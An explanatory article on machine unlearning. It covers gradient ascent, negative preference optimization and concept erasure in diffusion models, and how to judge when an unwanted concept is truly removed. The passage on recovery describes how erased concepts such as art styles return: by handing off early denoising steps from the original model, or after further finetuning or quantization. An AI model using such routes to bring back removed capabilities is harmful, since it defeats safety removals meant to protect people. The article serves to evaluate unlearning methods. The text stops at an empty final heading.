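# Update size and stopping in machine unlearning: how to tell when a concept is gone

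## What unlearning does and what it would mean to finish

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer reproduces chosen training data or produces a chosen concept. The data might be one person's records or the text of a copyrighted novel. The concept might be a painter's style, nudity, or the steps for making a weapon. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015, and much of the early work responded to the GDPR, the European data protection law that lets people demand the deletion of their personal data. Copyright disputes and safety worries about generative models have since become further reasons for unlearning.

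Unlike a database, which stores each record in one place, a trained model spreads the effect of each example throughout. As Bogen, Cooper and colleagues explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), nobody can find a single example among a model's parameters and cut it out. Developers therefore usually unlearn by training the finished model further, in small steps that push it away from the unwanted material, and they have to decide when to stop. A weak push is a less reliable sign of success than it seems, even though the push should weaken as the material disappears.

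### Loss, gradient and step size

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training measures the network's error with the loss, a single number that is higher when the output is worse. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. In gradient descent, the training program computes the gradient on a small batch of examples, moves every weight a little in the opposite direction to lower the loss, and repeats. Gradient ascent, a simple and crude way to unlearn, moves the weights along the gradient instead, to raise the ordinary training loss on the unwanted material.

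The step size, or learning rate, is the number that multiplies the gradient before the weights move. The gradient norm is the size of the gradient, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A toy model with two weights and a gradient of (3, 4) has a gradient norm of 5, and at a step size of 0.01 its weights move a distance of 0.05. Most training software for real models rescales the gradient before applying it, so the distance moved may not equal the step size times the norm.

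Training a model only to forget the unwanted material would soon damage everything else it has learned, so a common method also trains it to retain the rest. Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, write the objective as a forgetting loss plus a multiple of a retention loss. The forgetting loss is calculated on the forget set, which is the data, prompts or concept whose influence the developer wants to remove. The retention loss is calculated on the retain set, which is the data or abilities the model should keep. The forgetting gradient is the part of the weight update that comes from the forget set.

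### How language models and image models produce their output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) uses the example "The capital of Germany is", after which the model should give "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" an even smaller one. To write a sentence, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.

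The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token was "Berlin" and the model gave it probability 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. At probability 0.01 the loss is about 4.6, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Gradient ascent on this loss therefore has no maximum at which to stop, and a long enough run can ruin the model.

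Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. During training, the program mixes random noise into an image and has the network predict that noise; the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. Generation starts from pure noise. At each of perhaps 50 steps, the network predicts the noise and the software removes some of it, until a picture is left. *Diffusion Models* (Maleki and Pourmoazemi, 2025) derives the whole procedure from basic probability. Stable Diffusion, the open model used in much of the research on erasing concepts, does all this on a compressed version of the image. A separate text encoder turns the user's prompt into numbers that feed into every denoising step.

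The prompt steers the picture through classifier-free guidance, a technique from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. They trained one network to make two kinds of prediction, by blanking out the description of the image at random for a fraction of the training examples. At each step of generation, the software asks for the noise prediction twice, once with the prompt and once without, and combines the results:

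guided prediction = unprompted prediction + *s* × (prompted prediction − unprompted prediction)

The number *s* is the guidance scale. At *s* = 1 the formula returns the plain prompted prediction. Larger values amplify the prompt's effect, which improves individual images but reduces their variety.

For unlearning, the difference in the brackets matters because it measures what the words of the prompt do to the picture. If the two predictions for "Van Gogh" agree at every step, typing "Van Gogh" has no effect at any guidance scale. Many erasure methods train for something close to this. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) gives a general form in which the edited model's prediction for "Van Gogh" should match the original model's prediction for a blander prompt such as "artist". Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), an influential early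 method, aims further. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) sets the training target by subtracting a multiple of the difference from the unprompted prediction, so that the concept's name steers the image away from the concept. Both targets concern what happens when somebody types the name, so the ability to paint in that style may remain in weights that training on the name did not change.

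### Data unlearning and concept unlearning

Data unlearning starts from an exact list of records, images or pages to remove, called the forget set. The reference is the retrained model, which is trained from scratch on everything except the forget set. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give different weights. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, therefore define success as keeping the distance between the distribution of models that unlearning produces and the distribution that retraining produces below a declared tolerance. Retraining a large model may be too expensive, but everyone can agree on what it means.

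The retrained model can still do well on the forget set. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a forget set of two circles and a star, taken from a dataset with many other circles and few other stars. A model trained without these three items still gets the circles right, because it learned from the other circles, but gets the star wrong. If the original model had not memorized any item in the forget set, data unlearning may require no change to it. Matching the retrained model can also require more than stopping the model from answering items in the forget set. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who must remove unauthorized worked solutions to mathematics problems. A model that no longer answers those problems has not unlearned the solutions if it keeps general mathematical skill that it would have lacked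 without them.

Concept unlearning has no such list. Its goal is to remove a concept such as "Van Gogh" or "nudity" from a model, wherever in the training data the concept came from. Triantafillou and colleagues sketch a reference for this too, a model retrained without any examples of the concept, but concede that in practice nobody may be able to specify that set of examples. Bogen and colleagues show the difficulty with Spiderman. Removing the copyrighted images leaves photographs of people in Halloween costumes, while removing everything related would take out comic books, spiders, the colors red and blue and the human figure. The same difficulty arises with text, where a request to "forget Stephen King", an example from Yoon and colleagues, could cover his life, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film versions.

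Retraining a model on filtered data can still leave a concept in place. Stable Diffusion 2.0 was trained from scratch on data filtered to remove explicit images, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota and colleagues then ran 4,703 prompts from a benchmark of inappropriate requests through it, and a detector found exposed body parts in 417 of the images, compared with 796 for the older version 1.4. We can't tell from these counts whether the filter missed some explicit images or the model produced nudity by combining elements of permitted ones, but either way this retrained model is not a good example of complete forgetting. *ActErase* (2026), which presents a newer erasure method, still lists among the weaknesses of filtering and retraining that prompts that look safe may bring the concept back.

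Researchers disagree about what "unlearning" should mean. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word for removing listed data, while Triantafillou and colleagues would call that "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing concepts. Both groups draw nearly the same distinction between the two tasks. Triantafillou and colleagues also dislike the terms "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning" because each could name either a procedure or its result. That complaint is fair, but it matters less if the terms name goals. Data unlearning then aims to match a model retrained without the listed items, and concept unlearning aims to remove the concept whatever its origin.

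### Three meanings of "finished"

In the strictest sense, data unlearning is finished when the model matches one retrained without the forget set. A low score on the forget set doesn't prove this by itself. A retrained language model will often give partly correct answers about a text it never saw, so a model that refuses every such question overshoots the target. For concepts, there is usually no retrained model to compare with. In *Generative Model Unlearning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drop the comparison for generative models altogether, arguing that having weights similar to a retrained model's is neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping the concept out of the output.

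A looser and far more common standard is that the concept no longer appears in ordinary outputs. Feng and colleagues make this measurable by generating outputs from a collection of normal prompts, scoring each output between 0 and 1 for the presence of the concept, and requiring the average score to fall below a tolerance. The result depends on what the scoring rule counts. Triantafillou and colleagues discuss a finding that language models, after gradient ascent or a gentler related method, stop producing the exact sentence in the forget set but produce paraphrases of it. Token probabilities must add up to one, so lowering the probability of one wording raises the probability of others.

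Finally, "finished" can mean that nobody can recover the concept by stated means. The formula of Feng and colleagues uses the worst case over a declared set of altered prompts instead of the average over normal ones. The means can also be something other than prompts. Yoon and colleagues cite work in which supposedly forgotten knowledge came back after a little further training, or after quantization, the routine step of storing weights at lower precision to save memory. A probe is a test that tries to bring out the concept by some route other than an ordinary prompt. Residual concept presence is whatever ability to produce the concept remains under stated test conditions. Nobody can try every route, so a claim that the concept can't be recovered applies only to the means it lists.

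A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, a model retrained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman matches its reference perfectly and may still draw Spiderman. A model can also stop producing a concept in response to ordinary prompts while still being able to draw it, as Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) found in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*. They erased ten kinds of object and three art styles from Stable Diffusion, one at a time, using UCE, a method that rewrites the weights connecting the prompt to the image. Given ordinary prompts, the edited models produced a recognizable example of the erased concept only 4.4% of the time. Lu and colleagues then ran the original model for the first 5 of 50 denoising steps and passed the still very noisy image to the edited model. Van Gogh's style came back, and the recognition rate across all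 the concepts rose to 42.7%. The noisy image did contain a hint from the original model, but the edited model carried out the other 45 steps.

### What each error costs

Under-forgetting means stopping while the model still holds more of the forget set than the retrained model would. The private record, style or dangerous instruction is still in the model. This is worse when the outputs look clean, because the developer may then act as if the unlearning were finished. Gandikota and colleagues presented ESD in 2023 as a permanent removal that made a model's weights safe to distribute, but Lu and colleagues later recovered erased concepts from models they had edited with it. Once the weights are public, the developer can't fix the copies with another round of unlearning.

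Over-forgetting means changing the model beyond the point where the retrained model would be, and it often damages other abilities. Related concepts tend to be damaged first. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh by changing weights that do not depend on the prompt, parts of his style also disappeared from the work of other painters. The damage can also reach unrelated concepts. Lu and colleagues used a classifier to check whether the edited models could still draw such concepts. The images passed 75.0% of the time after UCE and 52.2% of the time after gradient ascent, although gradient ascent held up far better than UCE against most of their attempts to recover the erased concept. This compares two methods rather than an early and a late stop of the same run, so it doesn't measure how much harm each extra step does, but it is a reason not to keep going just to be safe. Bogen and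 colleagues note that, at the extreme, a developer can make unlearning effective by removing so much that the model produces nothing useful.

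## Why the forgetting gradient should shrink as the concept disappears

An ideal unlearning update would shrink as less remains to be removed. Suppose the forget set contains the answer to a question. The original model gives this answer a probability of 0.99, while a model retrained without it would give it 0.1 because it sometimes guesses right. The update should lower the probability sharply at 0.99, less at 0.5 and not at all at 0.1. Below 0.1, it should raise the probability. The probability would then settle at 0.1 and extra steps would not change it, so nobody would have to decide when to stop.

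The forgetting gradient should shrink as the concept disappears, because if it is still large once the model has reached the reference level, each further step is over-forgetting. It also has to reach zero at that level. The gradient doesn't shrink this way under gradient ascent, and under the best-known replacement for gradient ascent it approaches zero at the wrong level.

### Learning slows down by itself, but its reversal doesn't

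In ordinary training, the gradient shrinks as the model learns the answer. A language model computes a score for each token, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. The probability *p* of a token is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, and the usual training loss for the correct token is −log *p*. The derivative of this loss with respect to the correct token's logit is *p* − 1. Gradient descent therefore raises that logit, and the size of the derivative, 1 − *p*, falls from 0.99 when *p* = 0.01 to 0.01 when *p* = 0.99.

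Gradient ascent uses the same derivative with the opposite sign. It pushes the logit down with a force of 0.01 when the model knows the answer almost perfectly, and 0.99 when the model has almost lost it. The push therefore grows as the text is forgotten, when by this argument it should shrink. Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Forgetting*, analyze the gradient over all the logits together. It fades to zero under descent, but under ascent it approaches a fixed vector, with −1 for the forgotten token and +1 for whichever wrong token has replaced it.

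Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, write the ascent gradient as the gradient of the probability multiplied by 1/*p*. They hold this factor mainly responsible for excessive unlearning, because it gives the most weight to tokens the model has already forgotten. Their form agrees with the logit gradient of 1 − *p*. The derivative of the probability with respect to its logit is *p*(1 − *p*), which is small when *p* is small, and multiplying it by 1/*p* gives 1 − *p*.

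The squared error used to train diffusion models behaves worse under gradient ascent. If the network's noise prediction is off by *e*, the loss is *e*² and its derivative is 2*e*. The gradient therefore shrinks as descent reduces the error, but grows as ascent increases it. This growth has no upper limit, whereas the gradient on a logit never exceeds 1 in magnitude.

A toy model shows how quickly gradient ascent can increase the error. The model has one parameter, which is also its prediction, and a step size of 0.05. Each ascent step on the squared error adds 0.05 × 2*e* to the error *e*, which multiplies it by 1.1. After 60 steps the error is about 300 times as large as at the start. Descent multiplies the error by 0.9 each time, so less than 0.2% of it remains after 60 steps. These figures are only illustrative, because a real network has millions of interacting weights and usually trains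 on rescaled gradients.

### Gradient ascent in image models

Real diffusion models break down on roughly this timescale. In *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues (2025) tried to remove individual celebrity faces from a model trained on 30,000 of them. They ran 60 steps of gradient ascent on each of six faces, one at a time. They measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when the two are more alike. On average, FID rose from 30.3 to 334.3. The target faces were certainly gone, but the model could no longer draw other faces either. They attribute this to the predicted noise, which grows in magnitude as ascent continues.

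There was no retrained model in that experiment, so it can't show where the run should have ended. A smaller one can. Alberti and colleagues added a picture of a T-shirt to a collection of handwritten digits, so that it made up 1% of the training data. The trained model then drew the T-shirt in 0.74% of its samples. They measured how unlikely each model considered the T-shirt, using the negative logarithm of its likelihood:

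| Model | Negative log-likelihood of the T-shirt | Inception Score of the samples |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 9.6 |
| Retrained without the T-shirt | 6.17 | 9.6 |
| Original after 100 steps of gradient ascent | 15.79 | 1.3 |

The Inception Score is higher when the generated images are varied and a classifier can recognize them. The ascent run started at 1.00, passed the retrained model's 6.17 and reached 15.79. Stopping earlier would have left the score closer to the retrained model's, but the ascent objective doesn't indicate when to stop.

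Mandal and Gottwald (2025) show the timing more clearly in *UNO*. Their model was a small variational autoencoder, which turns a few random numbers into an image without denoising steps. They trained it on handwritten digits, then tried to make it forget the digit 1 and used a classifier to measure the share of generated digits that were still 1s. Gradient ascent brought that share below 2% in an average of 0.024 seconds, or about five steps at 5.1 milliseconds each.

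The planned run was 530 steps. By step 49 the model had forgotten all the other digits too, and after the full run the FID was 612, against 20.7 for the original model. (Mandal and Gottwald calculated this FID with their own digit classifier, so it isn't comparable with the figures for faces.) Alternating each ascent step with a descent step on the digits to keep removed the 1s about as fast, but it also destroyed the other digits, with a final FID of 267. On a larger model of faces, both methods produced plain white images.

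Gradient ascent removed the 1s faster than any other method in this comparison on digits. Its update direction was good enough at first. The problem was that it kept pushing the model in that direction for more than 500 steps after the 1s were gone.

### Why the weights keep growing

The loss has no maximum for ascent to settle at, because the exponential of a finite logit is always positive, so *p* reaches zero only if the gap between that logit and the largest one becomes infinite. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that ascent can raise the loss in two ways, by lowering the forgotten token's logit or by raising the logits of other tokens. Raising the others can easily damage the model, because it promotes tokens that have nothing to do with the right answer.

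Garg and colleagues turned this into a proof about the weights. They consider a feedforward network, in which each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by its weights and the last layer outputs the logits. If gradient ascent drives the loss to infinity, the logits must grow without limit. If the last layer's inputs stay bounded, its weights must then grow without limit. If the inputs don't stay bounded, the gradient on those weights must reach arbitrarily large values at some steps. Another theorem extends the instability to earlier layers.

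These results assume that the loss goes to infinity, and they cover only pure ascent on feedforward layers, without a retention loss or the attention layers that language models also contain. Garg and colleagues tested some of the missing cases by combining ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set. The weights still grew excessively, and much faster in the feedforward layers than in the attention layers.

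Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran about 60 steps of gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta. At each step, they estimated how much the update would change the loss on the forget set and on other data by taking the dot product of the forgetting gradient with the gradient of each loss. The estimated harm to other data was about as large as the effect on the forget set, and it was worst between steps 20 and 40. Both effects then faded, except in the output layer, where they remained large. The researchers suggest that this layer was only rescaling its outputs, which pushed an unbounded objective further.

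A gradient ascent run can also end with small gradients after it has wrecked the model, so a developer who saw only the last few steps might mistake them for a sign of successful unlearning.

### A loss that fades

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) replaces the ascent loss with one that weakens as forgetting proceeds. Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts a method for training chatbots on pairs of answers, one of which people have marked as better. NPO drops the better answers and treats the forget set as the worse ones.

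Let *r* be the current probability of a forget-set answer divided by its probability under the original model. It starts at 1 and falls as the model forgets. The NPO loss for that answer is

loss = (2/*b*) × log(1 + *r*ᵇ)

where *b* is a positive number that the developer chooses. The derivative of log(1 + *r*ᵇ) with respect to log *r* is *b* × *r*ᵇ/(1 + *r*ᵇ). The original probability is a constant, so log *r* changes by exactly as much as the logarithm of the current probability, whose gradient is the one that gradient ascent uses. Multiplying the pieces together gives

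NPO gradient = *W* × gradient-ascent gradient, with *W* = 2*r*ᵇ/(*r*ᵇ + 1)

At the start *r* = 1 and *W* = 1, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. As *r* approaches zero, so does *W*, and it falls sooner when *b* is larger. With *b* = 0.1, *W* is still 0.77 when the answer has fallen to a hundredth of its original probability, and it reaches 0.18 only when the answer has fallen to 10⁻¹⁰ of that probability. With *b* = 1, *W* is already 0.02 at a hundredth. As *b* approaches zero, *W* stays near 1 for any *r*, and Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO then becomes gradient ascent.

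Whole answers can easily reach a ratio of 10⁻¹⁰ because their probability is a product over tokens. If each token in a 50-token answer drops from a probability of 0.9 to 0.57, or about 63% of its starting value, the probability of the whole answer falls to 0.63⁵⁰, or roughly 10⁻¹⁰, of its starting value. The model would still pick each of those tokens more often than not, given the ones before it. With *b* = 1, the forgetting gradient on this answer would already have practically vanished, so saturation would have come too early.

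A forgetting loss is called saturating if its gradient shrinks as the unwanted output becomes improbable. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines this precisely for language models. The size of the gradient with respect to the correct token's logit must stay below some function of the token's probability *p* that falls to zero as *p* does. Gradient ascent fails this test because its gradient approaches 1 as *p* falls. NPO passed at every checkpoint examined, with a gradient that shrinks in proportion to *p*ᵇ.

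The difference is easiest to see for a one-token answer that starts at 0.99, as in the example at the beginning. Here the ideal push is simply the distance to the retrained model's 0.1, and NPO uses *b* = 1. These are calculated values for illustration:

| Probability of the answer | Ideal push down | Gradient ascent | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
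| 0.1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | −0.10 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

NPO's push rises at first and then falls. At 0.1, where the ideal push is zero, NPO still pushes down, but five to six times more weakly than gradient ascent.

### How much slower NPO drifts

Zhang and colleagues also prove how much the weight *W* helps in a simple setting. The model is a logistic regression, which has a single layer of weights and sorts inputs into two classes, and it is trained without a retention loss. It has at least as many weights as there are examples to forget. The inputs have limited size and are nearly at right angles to each other, so forgetting one hardly affects the rest. Drift from the original model is measured as the change in the model's scores for the examples it is forgetting. Under these conditions, drift grows in proportion to the number of steps with gradient ascent,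 and in proportion to the logarithm of that number with NPO. Leaving constants aside, going from 100 steps to 10,000 multiplies the drift of gradient ascent by 100 but only doubles that of NPO.

The theorem explains the mechanism but makes no exact predictions for language models, which have many layers of weights instead of one, so the evidence for them is experimental. Zhang and colleagues used TOFU, a benchmark with 200 fictitious authors, each described in 20 question-answer pairs. Since the authors don't exist, a model can only have learned about them from this dataset. The researchers trained the chat version of Llama-2-7B on all 200 and then had it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. TOFU measures forget quality as the p-value of a statistical test for differences between the unlearned and the retrained model, and values above 0.05 count as meaningful forgetting.

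On the 1% task, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth step and then got drastically worse. Adding a retention loss did not move the peak. On the 5% and 10% tasks, forget quality also rose and then collapsed, never reaching 0.05. The model's general abilities dropped to zero and its answers became gibberish. Stopping early is therefore essential, but Zhang and colleagues report that the right time is "highly instance-dependent" and that they found no pattern in it, so a developer can't assume that the step that worked on one forget set will work on the next.

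NPO was much more stable. Its forget quality rose over several epochs (passes through the forget set) and then stayed level. On the 5% task, only the NPO methods reached a forget quality above 0.05. On the 10% task, NPO with a retention loss was the only method to do so while keeping most of the model's abilities.

Two details of the set-up weaken the plateau as evidence that NPO stops by itself. First, the step size fell steadily from the second epoch onward, so any method would have changed the model less in later epochs. This schedule can't fully explain the plateau, because gradient ascent used the same one and still collapsed. Second, the chart that compares forget quality with general ability shows each method at the epoch where its forget quality peaked. This is a fair way to compare the methods at their best, but anyone using them in practice would still have to find that epoch.

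Later results for NPO have been less favorable. Wang and colleagues ran it on the 5% task with Llama-2-7B and found that the average *W* fell rapidly from 1 to 0, as expected from the formula. They conclude that much of the benefit resembles early stopping, although *W* also tends to be larger for examples that the model can forget with little harm to the rest. Their benchmark used a retention term throughout. General ability on this task fell from 0.63 to 0.53 with NPO and to zero with gradient ascent, and forget quality was far below 0.05 for every method they tried. The model version, retention term and run length all differed from those of Zhang and colleagues, so these findings don't refute the earlier result, but they suggest that it depends on the settings.

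Wang and colleagues got better retention by applying the weight to each token separately. In the simplest version, they multiply each token's ascent term by a power of that token's current probability. This cancels the 1/*p* factor, and general ability on the 5% task stayed at 0.64. However, this version was further from the retrained model than NPO was, as measured by forget quality.

### Passing the right point slowly

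NPO shrinks the gradient as the answer's probability falls, but because *W* is positive whenever *r* is positive, the gradient reaches zero only when the probability does. The retrained model usually gives the answer some probability above zero, such as the 0.1 in the example. NPO reaches that level more slowly than gradient ascent does, but then continues to lower the probability.

How much extra time this gives the developer depends on *b*. In a toy model with one logit and *b* = 1, the probability eventually becomes inversely proportional to the number of steps. Getting from 0.01 to 0.001 then takes about ten times as many steps as getting from 0.1 to 0.01, whereas gradient ascent needs roughly the same number for each. With a slower decline, a developer who checks the model at intervals is more likely to catch it near the right level, but still has to decide what that level is and when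 the model has reached it.

The sources disagree about whether NPO belongs with gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues stress that its loss, unlike the ascent loss, has a lower bound. *Unlearners Can Lie* groups the two as objectives that lead to uncontrolled optimization, and Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, write that NPO remains unstable because it is still based on ascent. The lower bound matters less than it seems to, because the loss reaches its bound of zero only at *r* = 0, which again requires an infinite gap between logits. Zhang and colleagues themselves think some divergence is necessary and perhaps unavoidable in unlearning, and they present NPO as a way to slow it down.

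Huang and colleagues support their view with an experiment on TOFU. They either subtracted a multiple of the forget-set loss from the retention loss (gradient ascent) or added it (ordinary descent). For every multiple they tried, the ascent version moved further from the original model and lost more general ability. This shows that the instability comes with the change of sign. But the comparison is lopsided, because the descent version was learning the forget set better, so nothing pushed it away from the original model.

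Near the original model, a retention loss doesn't give gradient ascent a stopping point. The original model fits both the forget set and the retain set well, so both gradients are close to zero there. After a small displacement, ascent pushes the model outward and the retention loss pulls it back, both in proportion to the displacement. If the pull is stronger, the model returns to where it started and has forgotten nothing; otherwise, it moves away at an increasing rate. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) analyzes a fuller version with many weights and random batches, and derives a threshold for the curvature of the combined loss above which the updates leave the original minimum. The model must leave that minimum to forget, but the threshold doesn't determine where it ends up.

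Farther out, the forgetting and retention pushes can balance, and a saturating loss makes this more likely because its push fades. But they may balance at the wrong point. Yin and colleagues found that models unlearned with a retention loss nearly always settled with more knowledge of the forget set than the retrained model had. NPO can therefore forget too much when run alone and too little when run with a retention loss. Other objectives have a resting point at a level the developer chooses.

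Choosing when to stop only helps if unlearning brings the model close to the retrained one at some point, which this section has so far assumed. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) shows that it may not. When the forget set and the retain set are statistically related, even by a simple correlation, raising the loss on one also affects the other. In the paper's logistic regression example, combining ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set moved the model progressively away from the retrained model, and it could settle further away than the original had been. In such a case, a shrinking gradient would not show that the concept was gone, and a well-chosen stopping time would not help, since the original might be better than any model produced along the way.

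## Ways to control the size of an unlearning update

NPO slows the fall in an unwanted answer's probability but doesn't set a level at which the fall should stop. For more control, a developer can change the loss by adding a target, a boundary or a weight that shrinks the gradient as forgetting proceeds. The developer can also compute the gradient as usual and rescale it before updating the model. Rescaling is easier to add to an existing method, but the size of the rescaled gradient may have little to do with how much is left to forget.

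### A fixed target for the prediction

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), from 2023, gives the edited model a prediction to move towards. The developer supplies only the concept's name. A frozen copy of the original model makes one noise prediction without the name, *u*, and one with it, *c*. ESD's target is *u* − *k* × *d*, where *d* = *c* − *u* and the developer chooses the multiple *k*. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives the loss as the squared distance between this target and the edited model's prediction when it receives the name:

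loss = (prediction − (*u* − *k* × *d*))²

The derivative of the squared error with respect to the prediction is 2 × (prediction − target), or twice the remaining gap. The gradient for each weight is this derivative multiplied by the prediction's sensitivity to that weight. As long as the sensitivities stay about the same, the gradient shrinks in proportion to the gap as training moves the prediction toward the target.

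The edited model starts as a copy of the original, so its first prediction is *c* = *u* + *d*, and the starting gap is (1 + *k*) × *d*. The multiple sets both the size of the first push and the place where training rests:

| Multiple *k* | Resting prediction | Starting gap | Gap left when the name has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *u* | *d* | 0 |
| 1 | *u* − *d* | 2*d* | *d* |
| 3 | *u* − 3*d* | 4*d* | 3*d* |

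In the one-parameter toy model from the previous section, each descent step removes 10% of the gap. The prediction passes *u* on the third step with *k* = 3 and on the seventh with *k* = 1. With *k* = 0 it approaches *u* but never reaches it. At *k* = 1, the gradient is still half its original size when typing "Van Gogh" no longer makes a difference, so training continues until the name steers the picture away from his style. There is no obvious reason a model retrained without Van Gogh would do that, so any positive *k* probably makes training settle past the retrained model.

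Some later researchers suspected that ESD's weaknesses came from its target. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) tried ESD at strengths 1 and 3 for removing nudity. It speculates that steering away from the concept was the wrong goal, since other methods built on the same idea also struggled to reduce nudity past a certain point. *All but One* (2023) describes a successor to ESD that uses the unprompted prediction as its target (*k* = 0). Its developers suspected that the guidance term made ESD unstable. But the paper also reports that both methods distorted the content and layout of images before they erased the concept well, so changing *k* does not seem to have been enough.

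ESD is still used as a baseline. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version for flow-matching models, which predict the velocity that carries noise towards an image instead of predicting the noise. In *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), ESD runs at strength 1 for 200 steps with a learning rate of 0.0001. Gandikota and colleagues used the same strength to erase artists' styles, but ran 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.00001. The objective has a point where training would settle, but both set-ups stop after a fixed number of steps, so the developer can't assume that the model has reached it.

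Other methods use random noise as the target. In *Unleashing Uncertainty*, Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues (2025) trained a model that generates ten classes of small images to output pure noise when asked for a forbidden class. They weighted the loss by how noisy the training image was, from 1 for the cleanest images down to 0.37 for the noisiest, because the details that identify a class are clearest in clean images. This weight doesn't change as the model forgets. After 1,000 steps, a classifier didn't recognize the forbidden class in any image for nine of the ten classes. For the tenth, birds, it labeled every image a bird, apparently because it mistook noise for birds.

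Training toward a noise target can also overshoot the retrained model. Alberti and colleagues ran EraseDiff, an earlier method of this kind, on the digits model that had memorized a T-shirt. After 100 steps, the T-shirt's negative log-likelihood was 12.04, about twice the retrained model's 6.17, and the Inception Score had fallen from 9.6 to 5.1. A fixed target gives training a stopping point, but the developer still has to choose the right target.

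### Penalties that apply only near the concept

A margin limits the forgetting penalty to outputs that still resemble the concept. *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (Choi, An and colleagues, 2026) uses a margin for generators that turn random noise into a finished image in a single pass. These generators have no intermediate noise predictions to edit, so the control has to act on the image itself.

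Their method first runs 512 real pictures of the forgotten class through a pretrained image network and averages the resulting features into an anchor. It then measures the cosine distance between the anchor and the features of each image that the generator produces. This distance depends on the angle between the two lists of features and is zero when they point the same way. An image at distance *D* incurs one of two costs:

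- If *D* is less than the margin *m*, the cost is a constant times (*m* − *D*), which pushes the image away from the anchor.
- Otherwise, the cost is another constant times the squared difference between the image and the one the original generator made from the same noise.

The first loss has the same slope everywhere inside the margin, so it pushes each image at full strength until the image crosses the boundary, then stops. The average push over a batch shrinks as fewer images remain inside. If the share of images inside the margin falls from 10% to 1%, the average push drops to roughly a tenth of its initial value.

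Once an image that began as a ship leaves the margin, the second loss term has the unwanted effect of pulling it back towards the original ship. A further network compares the generator's whole output with the original output, which also contained ships. The formula can therefore leave images near the boundary instead of moving them well away from it, which may be one reason some ships remain.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on two generators of small images, removing automobiles, frogs and ships one at a time. An independent classifier counted how many images of the forgotten class each generator still produced. FID on the remaining classes measured the damage:

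| Generator and method | Average reduction in the forgotten class | Average FID |
|---|---|---|
| First generator, original | – | 4.6 |
| First generator, margin method | 85.5% | 7.0 |
| First generator, gradient ascent | 74.2% | 147.0 |
| Second generator, original | – | 8.0 |
| Second generator, margin method | 92.4% | 19.5 |
| Second generator, gradient ascent | 79.9% | 70.7 |

In some cases, which the averages don't show, ascent removed more than the margin method. On the first generator, it cut ships by 95.4%, compared with 85.2%, but raised FID to 208.8.

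The margin has to be quite precise. When Choi and colleagues varied it for ships on the first generator, 0.34 worked best. At 0.30 or less, traces of ships remained, and at 0.40 or more, the penalty damaged neighboring classes. The forgetting penalty turns off automatically, but the developer needs a separate measurement to know whether the margin was right, and Choi and colleagues could tell only by checking the finished models with the classifier and FID.

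For text-to-image models, *TILDE* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2026) puts a threshold on a score from CLIP, a network that rates how well an image matches a text. The score is averaged over several descriptions of the concept, such as "a photo of Pikachu". Images at or below the threshold have zero energy. Above it, the energy rises exponentially, so the push is strongest on images that show the concept most clearly. George and colleagues explain that a penalty without a threshold would also push on harmless images that only slightly resemble the concept.

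TILDE also specifies the mixture of images that the model should produce once training settles. For each prompt, the target probability of an image is its original probability multiplied by *e* to the power of minus its energy, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. A mixture of this form changes the original less than any other that brings the average energy down to the same chosen limit. Harmless images keep their original proportions relative to each other.

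The resting point can still include the concept. Suppose 90% of the original images for a prompt show Pikachu and have an energy of 3, while the other 10% have an energy of 0. Multiplying 0.9 by *e*⁻³ gives about 0.045, so after rescaling, Pikachu still appears in 0.045/(0.045 + 0.1), or 31%, of the images. With an energy of 6, it appears in about 2%. The penalty can therefore be too small even if the model is trained perfectly. Developers can set a similar margin on a language model's scores.

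### Weights for answers and tokens

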